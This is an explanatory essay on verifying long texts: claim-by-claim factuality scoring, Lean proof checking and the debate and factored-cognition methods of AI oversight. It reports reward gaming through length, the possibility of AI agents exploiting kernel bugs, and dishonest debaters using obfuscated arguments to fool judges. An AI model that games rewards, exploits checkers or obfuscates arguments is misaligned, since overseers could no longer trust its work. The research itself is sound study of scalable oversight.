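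precision = *S* / *T*

recall = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The choice of *K* can decide which text wins. Suppose a short text has 20 claims, all supported, and a long one has 100 claims, of which 70 are supported:

| Text | F1@20 | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Short, all claims supported | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Long, 70% of claims supported | 0.82 | 0.70 |

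Both settings are in use. *FactAlign* (2024) set *K* to 100 for answers meant to include as many details as possible. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used about 20 for biographies and general instructions.

The source of evidence also affects the results. *FactAlign* replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money, and its counts of supported claims per text still correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's. The correlation for unsupported claims was only 0.82, which is a drawback if the purpose is to find errors.

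### How the split sets the score

Everything in the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry and the Fields Medal" is true except the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize first awarded two years after Curie's death.

| Split | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth, year of birth, and each of the three prizes | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Birth, and all the prizes together | 2 | 1 | 50% |
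| Whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0% |

As with partial credit for a program repair, the 80% score is more useful for comparing systems and the 0% score for deciding whether to print the sentence. A splitter could also list "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" as a sixth claim, which would raise the 80% to 83% without adding information.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured this effect on biographies that 12 language models had written about 500 people. They kept the texts and the checker fixed and changed only the splitter. These are four of their seven set-ups:

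| Splitter | Claims per text | Average score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, based on a philosophical theory of atomic facts | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% |
| FActScore's | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% |
| WiCE's | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% |
| Rules of grammar | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% |

The grammar-based splitter caused most of the spread. It produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and only 86% of its claims followed from the original sentence. The six set-ups that used a language model to split sentences had average scores within 2.3 points of each other.

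Splitting a text into more claims didn't reliably raise its score, either. The finest and coarsest splitters in the table gave the same average score, presumably because a fine splitter divides false statements as well as true ones. But the choice of splitter can reverse a close ranking. Alpaca 65B beat InstructGPT 44.0% to 40.1% with Wanner and colleagues' splitter and lost 42.8% to 43.2% with WiCE's.

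Wanner and colleagues recommend removing any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, so that errors introduced by the splitter don't lower a system's score. This raised the average with FActScore's splitter from 35.3% to 38.0%, but it didn't bring the six language-model set-ups closer together. They were still 2.4 points apart.

Human judgment is an imperfect standard for splitting text into claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT divided 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims.

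### Claims that are too small

A small claim separated from its text can also lose the information needed to show that it is false. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text that credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A race walker of the same name did win a medal there, so replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" in the claim isn't enough to identify the footballer. The checker finds the walker's medal and passes the claim.

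Adding more context to a claim can make it harder to check correctly. If the claim describes a player as "the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF", a reliable source about her career may fail to support it because the source leaves out her birthday. A wrong birthday would also make a true claim about her career look false. Gunjal and Durrett want "molecular" facts, which contain only enough context to identify the subject.

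They tested 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. A verdict was correct only if it agreed with the human label and rested on a document about the right person:

| Form of the claim | Average words | Correct overall | Correct on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claim as split | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| SAFE's rewriting | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular fact | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |
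| Simple rewriting with context | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |

Context helped, but the checker still missed most of the unsupported claims. This set is deliberately hard, and most people in ordinary texts are easier to identify.

Simple rewriting was the most accurate overall but often added too much detail. In a separate test, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that the extra detail could make a checker reject a supported claim in 9.6% of cases, compared with 1.7% for SAFE's more cautious rewriting. Molecular facts were a compromise between the two approaches. In a sample of only 25 claims, Gunjal and Durrett judged that 52% of the molecular facts had the right amount of context, compared with 24% for SAFE and 16% for simple rewriting.

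### When splitting helps the checker

Some users need one verdict on a whole text instead of a percentage. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested whether splitting the text into claims makes that verdict more accurate. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%. VeriScore, one of the splitters, extracts only verifiable claims.

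| Text | Checker | Not split | VeriScore's splitter | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia sentences | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting a text into claims tends to help weak checkers and long texts, and to harm strong checkers and short texts. Splitting clearly harmed MiniCheck on single sentences. The benefits were small, and AlignScore was barely better than guessing with or without splitting. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker of that name, had already found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, at two to four times the cost.

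Hu and colleagues inspected cases where splitting a text into claims had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. They found claims that left out context, were ambiguous, repeated each other or changed the original meaning. FActScore's splitter mostly divided texts too finely, while VeriScore's tended to omit information. For example, VeriScore's dropped a whole sentence about what the Su-57 fighter jet's success would depend on.

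They describe the trade-off with a simple model. Let *A* be the checker's accuracy when it has good evidence, *e* the chance that one search brings back misleading evidence, and *E* the combined chance of an error in the splitting or in any of the searches. Then:

accuracy without splitting = *A*(whole text) × (1 − *e*)

accuracy with splitting = *A*(small claim) × (1 − *E*)

Splitting raises *A*, but *E* grows with every claim. Suppose each search fails 5% of the time and the splitting is perfect. A weak checker gives the right verdict on 70% of whole texts and 90% of split texts. For a strong checker, the figures are 88% and 93%.

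| Number of claims | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
| Not split | 66.5% | 83.6% |
| 2 | 81.2% | 83.9% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| 8 | 59.7% | 61.7% |

The weak checker gains from a split into five claims, while the strong one loses almost 12 points. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure the error rates in their model. The model also assumes that one bad search ruins the verdict. That is roughly true if a text fails when any claim fails, but a bad search matters much less when the score is the percentage of claims that are supported. With 30 claims, it moves a FActScore by about three points.

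An experiment with Bing Chat's answers fits the model. Hu and colleagues built texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of claims was never higher than the number of sentences, so FActScore, which takes several facts from each sentence, probably splits text too finely for this purpose.

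*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim into smaller ones helped only when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence. When the checker received the same evidence for every part, splitting brought no reliable benefit and sometimes made the results worse.

### Repairing the split

One remedy is to have a model look for splitting errors and redo the split. For GPT-4o-mini on the ChatGPT answers, this raised balanced accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's splitter and from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's. Most of the gain with FActScore's splitter was accuracy that splitting had lost, since the checker scored 65.3% without splitting.

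Another approach is to fit the size of the claims to the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers often do best with claims larger than the smallest possible ones. A small model, trained with the checker's own confidence as feedback, decided how far to split the claims, and accuracy rose by an average of 12 points. A checker can be confident and wrong, so this feedback is less reliable than a set of correct answers.

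*The Warrant Gap* (2026) keeps the small claims but has the model check each one again alongside the full original claim. This could help with Ann Jansson if the original claim mentions football, but not if only an earlier paragraph does.

### Checking research reports

The strongest newer systems split text into fewer pieces. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for the long reports that AI research agents write. It checks one sentence at a time but reads the whole report for context, then searches repeatedly and queries each document it finds. If any part of a sentence is wrong or unproven, the whole sentence gets that label, so the Curie sentence would fail. On the paper's own benchmark, the checker was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE.

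Huang and colleagues had difficulty getting correct labels for that benchmark. They asked specialists with doctoral-level training to check reports in their own fields, and hid test claims with known answers among the claims to be checked. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five of the test claims contained a planted error, so rejecting all of them would have scored higher.

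The specialists then reviewed cases where the existing labels disagreed with a series of increasingly capable AI checkers, which had to supply evidence. After four rounds, accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. People seem to be much better at judging a dispute when they can see the evidence than at finding errors alone, although some of the improvement must come from the better checkers and from reviewing the same claims repeatedly. The method also lets an AI checker influence the labels later used to grade it, which may favour DeepFact's own system over SAFE.

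*EAVer* (2026) gives the whole job to one agent. The agent lists the claims with its confidence in each, groups them by subject, and searches only for groups with at least one low-confidence claim. This saves many searches and keeps related claims together. But if every claim in a group has high confidence, the agent looks none of them up, so a false claim in that group can pass.

### Scores as training targets

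Developers also use claim-by-claim scores to train models. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods of training models to be more factual and compared them on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None of the methods made the model significantly more factual overall.

Part of the problem was that one method's reward favored longer answers. The reward was *S* / (1 + *T*), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims, so five supported claims out of five scored 0.83 and 20 out of 20 scored 0.95. A model can therefore get a higher reward by adding true statements that nobody asked for, and 36% of that method's biographies contained some. VeriScore, which Amatya and colleagues used for grading, doesn't check relevance. When they removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers.

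### What the text leaves out

A text can contain only true and relevant claims and still omit the main point. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the succession and says that she was queen, but doesn't explain how she regained her place. Every claim in it can be true, so the omission doesn't lower the score.

F1@*K* penalises a text for having too few facts, but it gives every true fact equal credit. Adding the name of Mary's favourite musician would raise the score as much as adding the missing step in her path to the throne. To detect that omission, someone has to decide beforehand what the biography should contain and list it in a rubric.

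### True events in a misleading order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether checkers notice a false story made of true events. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who breaks up with him and later goes out with John. If the text puts the evening with John first, that evening appears to have provoked the violence, and the blame shifts from Mike to Amy even though every event happened.

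The MontageLie benchmark has 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. For each one, GPT-4o-mini listed the events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary in which the events happened in the shuffled order. People who reviewed 200 of the new summaries found that nearly all kept the events intact but changed the meaning.

Each checker scored the true and false summaries against the source. The results are the chance that a true summary gets a higher score than a false one, so guessing gives 50%:

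| Method | Average result | Result on the hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole summary | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore did no better than chance. The false summaries wrongly state that one event came after another, but the splitter discards that statement. The same model detected more errors when it was given the whole summary, though it was still often wrong. The test used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long stories better.

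The danger extends beyond summaries. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that feeds of accurate posts can lead AI agents to false conclusions.

Zheng and colleagues' proposed fix, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions, checks each claim, and compares the order of events in the summary with their order in the source. It gained almost 15 points over FActScore but only one point over reading the whole summary without splitting it, so most of the gain over FActScore made up for what splitting had lost.

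The repair also weights every pair of events equally. Ten events make 45 pairs, and swapping two neighbouring events puts only one pair in the wrong order. A summary with that one error and no false events still scores about 98%, even if the swapped events are Mike's violence and Amy's evening with John.

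## Proofs checked by computer

Splitting a story into claims discards the connections between them, so a checker can fail to notice that true events are in the wrong order. A formal proof keeps the connections between its steps, and a program checks that each step follows from the particular earlier results it depends on. If the program accepts every step, the conclusion holds no matter how long the proof is.

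Mathematicians write computer-checked proofs in a proof assistant, a system with its own language for definitions, theorems and proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can use. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. People needed about 20 work-years to formalize a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026, AI agents at Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

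### How Lean checks a proof

The user starts with a formal statement, such as "*n* − 1 is less than *n* for every natural number *n*". Nobody can prove this statement in Lean, even though it looks obvious. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so subtraction stops there and 0 − 1 equals 0. When *n* is 0, the statement becomes "0 is less than 0", which is false.

If the user adds the condition that *n* is greater than 0, there is a short proof:

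1. Since *n* isn't 0, it equals *m* + 1 for some natural number *m*.
2. Therefore *n* − 1 equals *m*.
3. Since *m* is less than *m* + 1, *n* − 1 is less than *n*.

Each step in a Lean proof follows from a definition or an earlier theorem. A person or an AI system can find the steps by any method, because a small program called the kernel must check them all before Lean accepts the proof.

The rule for subtraction can also make an impossible problem solvable. In ordinary arithmetic, no number satisfies *n* − 1 = *n*, but in Lean's natural numbers 0 does. An AI system asked to prove that a solution exists could therefore submit a valid proof. The kernel would correctly accept it. The fault would lie in the formal statement, just as hidden tests can be a poor specification of a bug fix.

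### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow a regular pattern. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

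The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Two other mathematicians also published their own checks: Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Together, these checks covered the following possible faults:

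| Possible fault | Check | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Reviewed Mathlib's statement | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| The code doesn't compile | Built all 175,187 files without errors | Sutherland, Rubinstein and dozens of others |
| The Mathlib files contain altered definitions | Compared them byte for byte with the official copies | Sutherland |
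| The code proves a different theorem | Compared the theorem with a separate file that states it using only Mathlib | Lean and Mathlib communities, Sutherland |
| The proof assumes something unproved | Listed its axioms and found only Lean's three standard ones | Sutherland, Rubinstein |
| A bug in the kernel lets a false proof through | Ran independently written checkers as well as Lean's kernel | Lean and Mathlib communities, Sutherland, Rubinstein |

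Running the same kernel again wouldn't reveal a bug in it, because it would make the same mistake each time. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a spike in newly found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner hasn't seen one try without being asked to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound.

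These checks can be fast, but they can also require a large computer. Con-leche checked the exported proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

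Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is short enough to read. It requires every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero to have real part 1/2, with two exceptions. These are the negative even numbers, where zeros are already known, and *s* = 1, where the function has no ordinary value but Lean has to assign one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so Alpöge didn't have to write one to go with the proof.

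The release also proves the hypothesis for a larger family, the Dirichlet L-functions, using its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines these clause by clause. Two of them require the real part of *s* to be strictly greater than 0. Allowing it to equal 0 would make them false, because some of these functions have zeros where the real part is 0.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein compiled it, checked its axioms and compared its statements with the originals, and six kernels accepted it. The shorter proof adds little certainty, but it leaves far less code to study.

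### Errors in the published proof of a true theorem

Formalizing an existing proof can reveal mistakes that readers missed. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages.

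Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presents a complete Lean version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but 34 places needed a more noteworthy departure from it. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves the theorem by a different route.

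The statement of the classification is much harder to check than that of the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the sporadic groups. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines contain the definitions a reader would need to check. When Buzzard wrote the post in November, he had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considered Axiom's proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement was right.

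That evidence helps rule out one kind of mistake. If the definitions left out a sporadic group, the theorem would be false, so it would have no valid proof. But if a definition included extra groups, the list would be too long and the theorem would be easier to prove. Lean would accept that proof too, so someone still has to read the definitions.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Buzzard gives an example of a harmless mistake, in which someone formalizes Fermat's Last Theorem as "*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3" but forgets to require positive numbers. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and anyone trying to prove it will eventually notice. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis required only that the nontrivial zeros have real part below 1, Lean would accept a proof of a result mathematicians have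 known since 1896.

A vague problem can also lead to a proof of the wrong thing, because Lean checks the proof of one reading of the problem but not whether that reading is the intended one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a vaguely worded problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and posted on a website. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof from Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, but it was unclear what Erdős had intended. People regarded the problem as fully solved only after Aristotle ran again and produced another formal proof on 6 January.

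*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, uses AI provers to find formal statements that don't match the intended problem. Its maintainers run the provers from time to time, and a run may solve a problem or show that its statement needs revision. They have corrected 291 unfaithful statements. Some mistranslated a clear problem, while others came from a written problem that lacked a detail or wasn't what its author intended. For Erdős Problem 978, several attempts at a formal statement led people to refine the original problem.

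Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers only part of a result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, some of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, though a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume it did.

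### How often translation changes the meaning

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. For the two newest systems, GPT-5.2 was the only judge. People then reviewed the rejected translations from GPT-5.2 with tools, and AI models reviewed the others:

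| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Rejected, with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

An expert also found 3 errors among 70 translations that GPT-5.2 produced with tools and both judges accepted. Counting errors that both judges missed, about 30% of the model's translations that compiled were probably wrong.

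According to one textbook statement, a nonempty set of matrices that is closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix. As with 0 − 1, the familiar notation follows a different rule in Lean, because Mathlib assigns an inverse of 0 to matrices that have none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean translation but doesn't contain the identity.

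Lean's error messages contributed to the problem of translations that compile but aren't faithful. When GPT-5.2 received these messages and no other tools, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, but the number accepted as faithful rose only from 45 to 127. A model can fix an error by changing what the statement means, so compiling is a poor target for translation.

The two newest models did far better, with only 4 confirmed errors among 54 rejected translations. Most of the other rejections were mistakes by the judge. The share of rejections that are mistaken should rise as translation errors become rarer. If a judge rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of translations are wrong, but only 8% are correct when 1% are wrong.

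The newest models may mistranslate more often than the low error counts suggest. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Research statements can also be much harder to translate. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib.

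### Correct code and a faulty paper

Even if the formal statement matches the theorem, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a wrong proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but it factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. The model instead used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the code compiled could have concluded that the original proof was right.

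*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a gap in ChatGPT's draft proof that the researchers found after Aristotle had finished a formal version in Lean. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary language, they discovered that Aristotle had repaired the gap, and they used its repair in their paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with its Lean code. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim the paper is wrong. The weaker estimate can be enough for the main theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger one can't rely on the Lean check.

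They also argue that resolving ambiguity in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This means that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of everything mathematicians might write, but it doesn't rule out high accuracy on ordinary textbook statements.

### Importance and understanding

Proofs are easy to check because a formal statement gives an exact criterion for success, and the kernel can apply it to every step with little computation. Most arguments outside mathematics have no such statement. A proof can pass the kernel's check even if its theorem is unimportant. Some enthusiasts want to formalize all known mathematics as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

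A verified proof may also leave mathematicians without an explanation. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to distil the ideas. Rubinstein has begun a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other hypotheses, but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

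## Long arguments broken into steps for a judge

Lean can check a 17-million-line proof because every step follows fixed rules. Most long arguments, such as the case that a large code change is safe, don't follow such rules, so a person or a trusted AI model has to judge them. If an argument is too long for one judge to follow, several judges can each check a piece, or one judge can check only the piece in dispute. AI safety researchers study both methods because they expect future systems to give answers that nobody can check as a whole.

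### Answering a question in separate pieces

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Ought, a non-profit research lab, worked on factored cognition, in which someone splits a question into subquestions and different people or models answer each one without seeing the rest. For example, to find out whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, one person can look up LostAlone, another can look up Guster, and a third can compare the two numbers without any other information.

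Harder questions need more levels of splitting, which soon requires more people than anyone could hire. Christiano proposed training models to do the pieces instead. As the researcher Beth Barnes explains on the podcast AXRP (2021), a model would first learn to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person would then split a larger task and pass the parts to the model, and a second model would learn to imitate the person and the first model working together. Each repetition would add a level to the tree of questions.

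All this depends on whether hard questions can be split in this way, which Ought tried to find out with human participants.

### Film reviews judged one step at a time

Ought's early experiments were small and used people who already knew the research, according to its chief executive, Stuhlmüller. Its main published test (Ought, 2020) used Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step.

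The judges hadn't read the review. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The claim passed only if every step passed. With subclaims, an argument had about four steps on average.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
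| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Quotations clearly helped, but splitting the argument into subclaims added very little. The results also overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. With another reasonable rule, the score in the last row falls to 55%, compared with 51% for a judge who rejected every claim. The choice of rule mattered a great deal because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

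Judges were especially bad at noticing missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. None showed that the reviewer was excited because of its politics, and the reviewer in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

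Ought planned to test larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words, but it moved to forecasting tools and later to Elicit, an AI research assistant. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), the researcher Wei Dai asked what had happened to the follow-up experiments, and nobody replied. Ought later described itself as a "product-driven research lab" and argued that building products was one of the best ways to improve AI safety. Its chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, was not sure whether anyone outside Elicit was still researching factored cognition. The change of strategy left open whether splitting much longer arguments works, since such inconsistent judgments of arguments with one to five steps are weak evidence either way.

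### Debate

Ought's judges had to check every step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having a second model do most of the searching for mistakes. Two models take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner, which encourages each model to expose the other's mistakes.

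In the version of debate that uses decomposition, the models narrow their dispute until the judge can settle it. Suppose one model writes a large change to a program and the other objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. The judge then only has to check which version the company runs.

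This can save a lot of work. If an argument has 1,000 steps and the objecting model knows which one is wrong, it can pick the half that contains the error, then half of that half, and reach the bad step in ten rounds. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with little computing power can decide problems far too hard for the judge to solve, but the proof assumes perfect players, who can find any flaw however long the search takes.

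### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics questions. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block these tricks. For example, a debater could use a vague term early and choose its meaning later. The remedy was to question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to where the term came up.

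The researchers found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there is a mistake, but neither knows where it is.

Such arguments are easy to construct in formal logic. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims: "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true by the rules of logic. So exactly one claim is false, and nobody knows which. The debater can defend each claim with two more in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

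The opponent can do no better than guess which half to attack. Checking steps at random doesn't help much either, unless the argument has many flaws. These are the chances of finding at least one bad step by checking 20 out of 1,000:

| Bad steps among 1,000 | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 88% |

To find a single bad step half the time, the judge would have to check 500.

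Some correct conclusions need long arguments, so a judge who distrusted all long arguments would reject them. But if the judge has an independent 0.1% doubt about each step of an honest 1,000-step argument, the chance that all the steps hold is only 37%. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up had around 30 steps before they were half complete, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

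A judge can sometimes recognise an obfuscated argument by its form. A dishonest debater might argue that a huge number is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some value and none above it. The opponent can run a quick test that proves a factor exists, but can't find the factor. The judge could learn that searching for factors is hard and that checking the proof behind the quick test is easier. Barnes and Christiano accept this, but say they could build obfuscated arguments without such a warning sign for all the physics questions they studied. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

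An honest debater can't always avoid long arguments by explaining how it really reached its answer. After years of practice, a physicist may see at once which approach to a problem will work, but need hundreds of steps to justify it to a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that a computation that is short for a model can be far too long to write out in a form people can judge.

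### Prover-estimator debate

In the original form of debate, the honest side loses if it can't locate the flaw in its opponent's argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. One model, the prover, splits its argument into subclaims. A second model, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a subclaim and claims that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something the judge can check. The prover is rewarded if it was right about the direction of the error and penalized if it was wrong.

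Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while giving no chance to all ten being true together. It can therefore reject the conclusion, which depends on all ten, without locating the flaw. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, the judge will find the subclaim true nine times in ten, and the prover gains 0.1 each time. The prover loses 0.9 the one time in ten it is false, so its average gain is zero. After two more rounds of splitting each claim into ten, the flaw is one of 1,000 small claims, and the estimator still doesn't need to find it.

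However, a dishonest estimator can attack a correct argument in the same way, by spreading small doubts over many subclaims. An honest prover can win only if small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong.

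Suppose 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least 50 of them are wrong, so each would need at least a 25% chance of being wrong for the conclusion to be certain to fail. This gives *ρ* = 4. A chain of 300 steps that must all hold is much more fragile. If each step has a 1 in 300 chance of being wrong, and no two fail together, one step is always wrong and the conclusion always fails, so *ρ* = 300.

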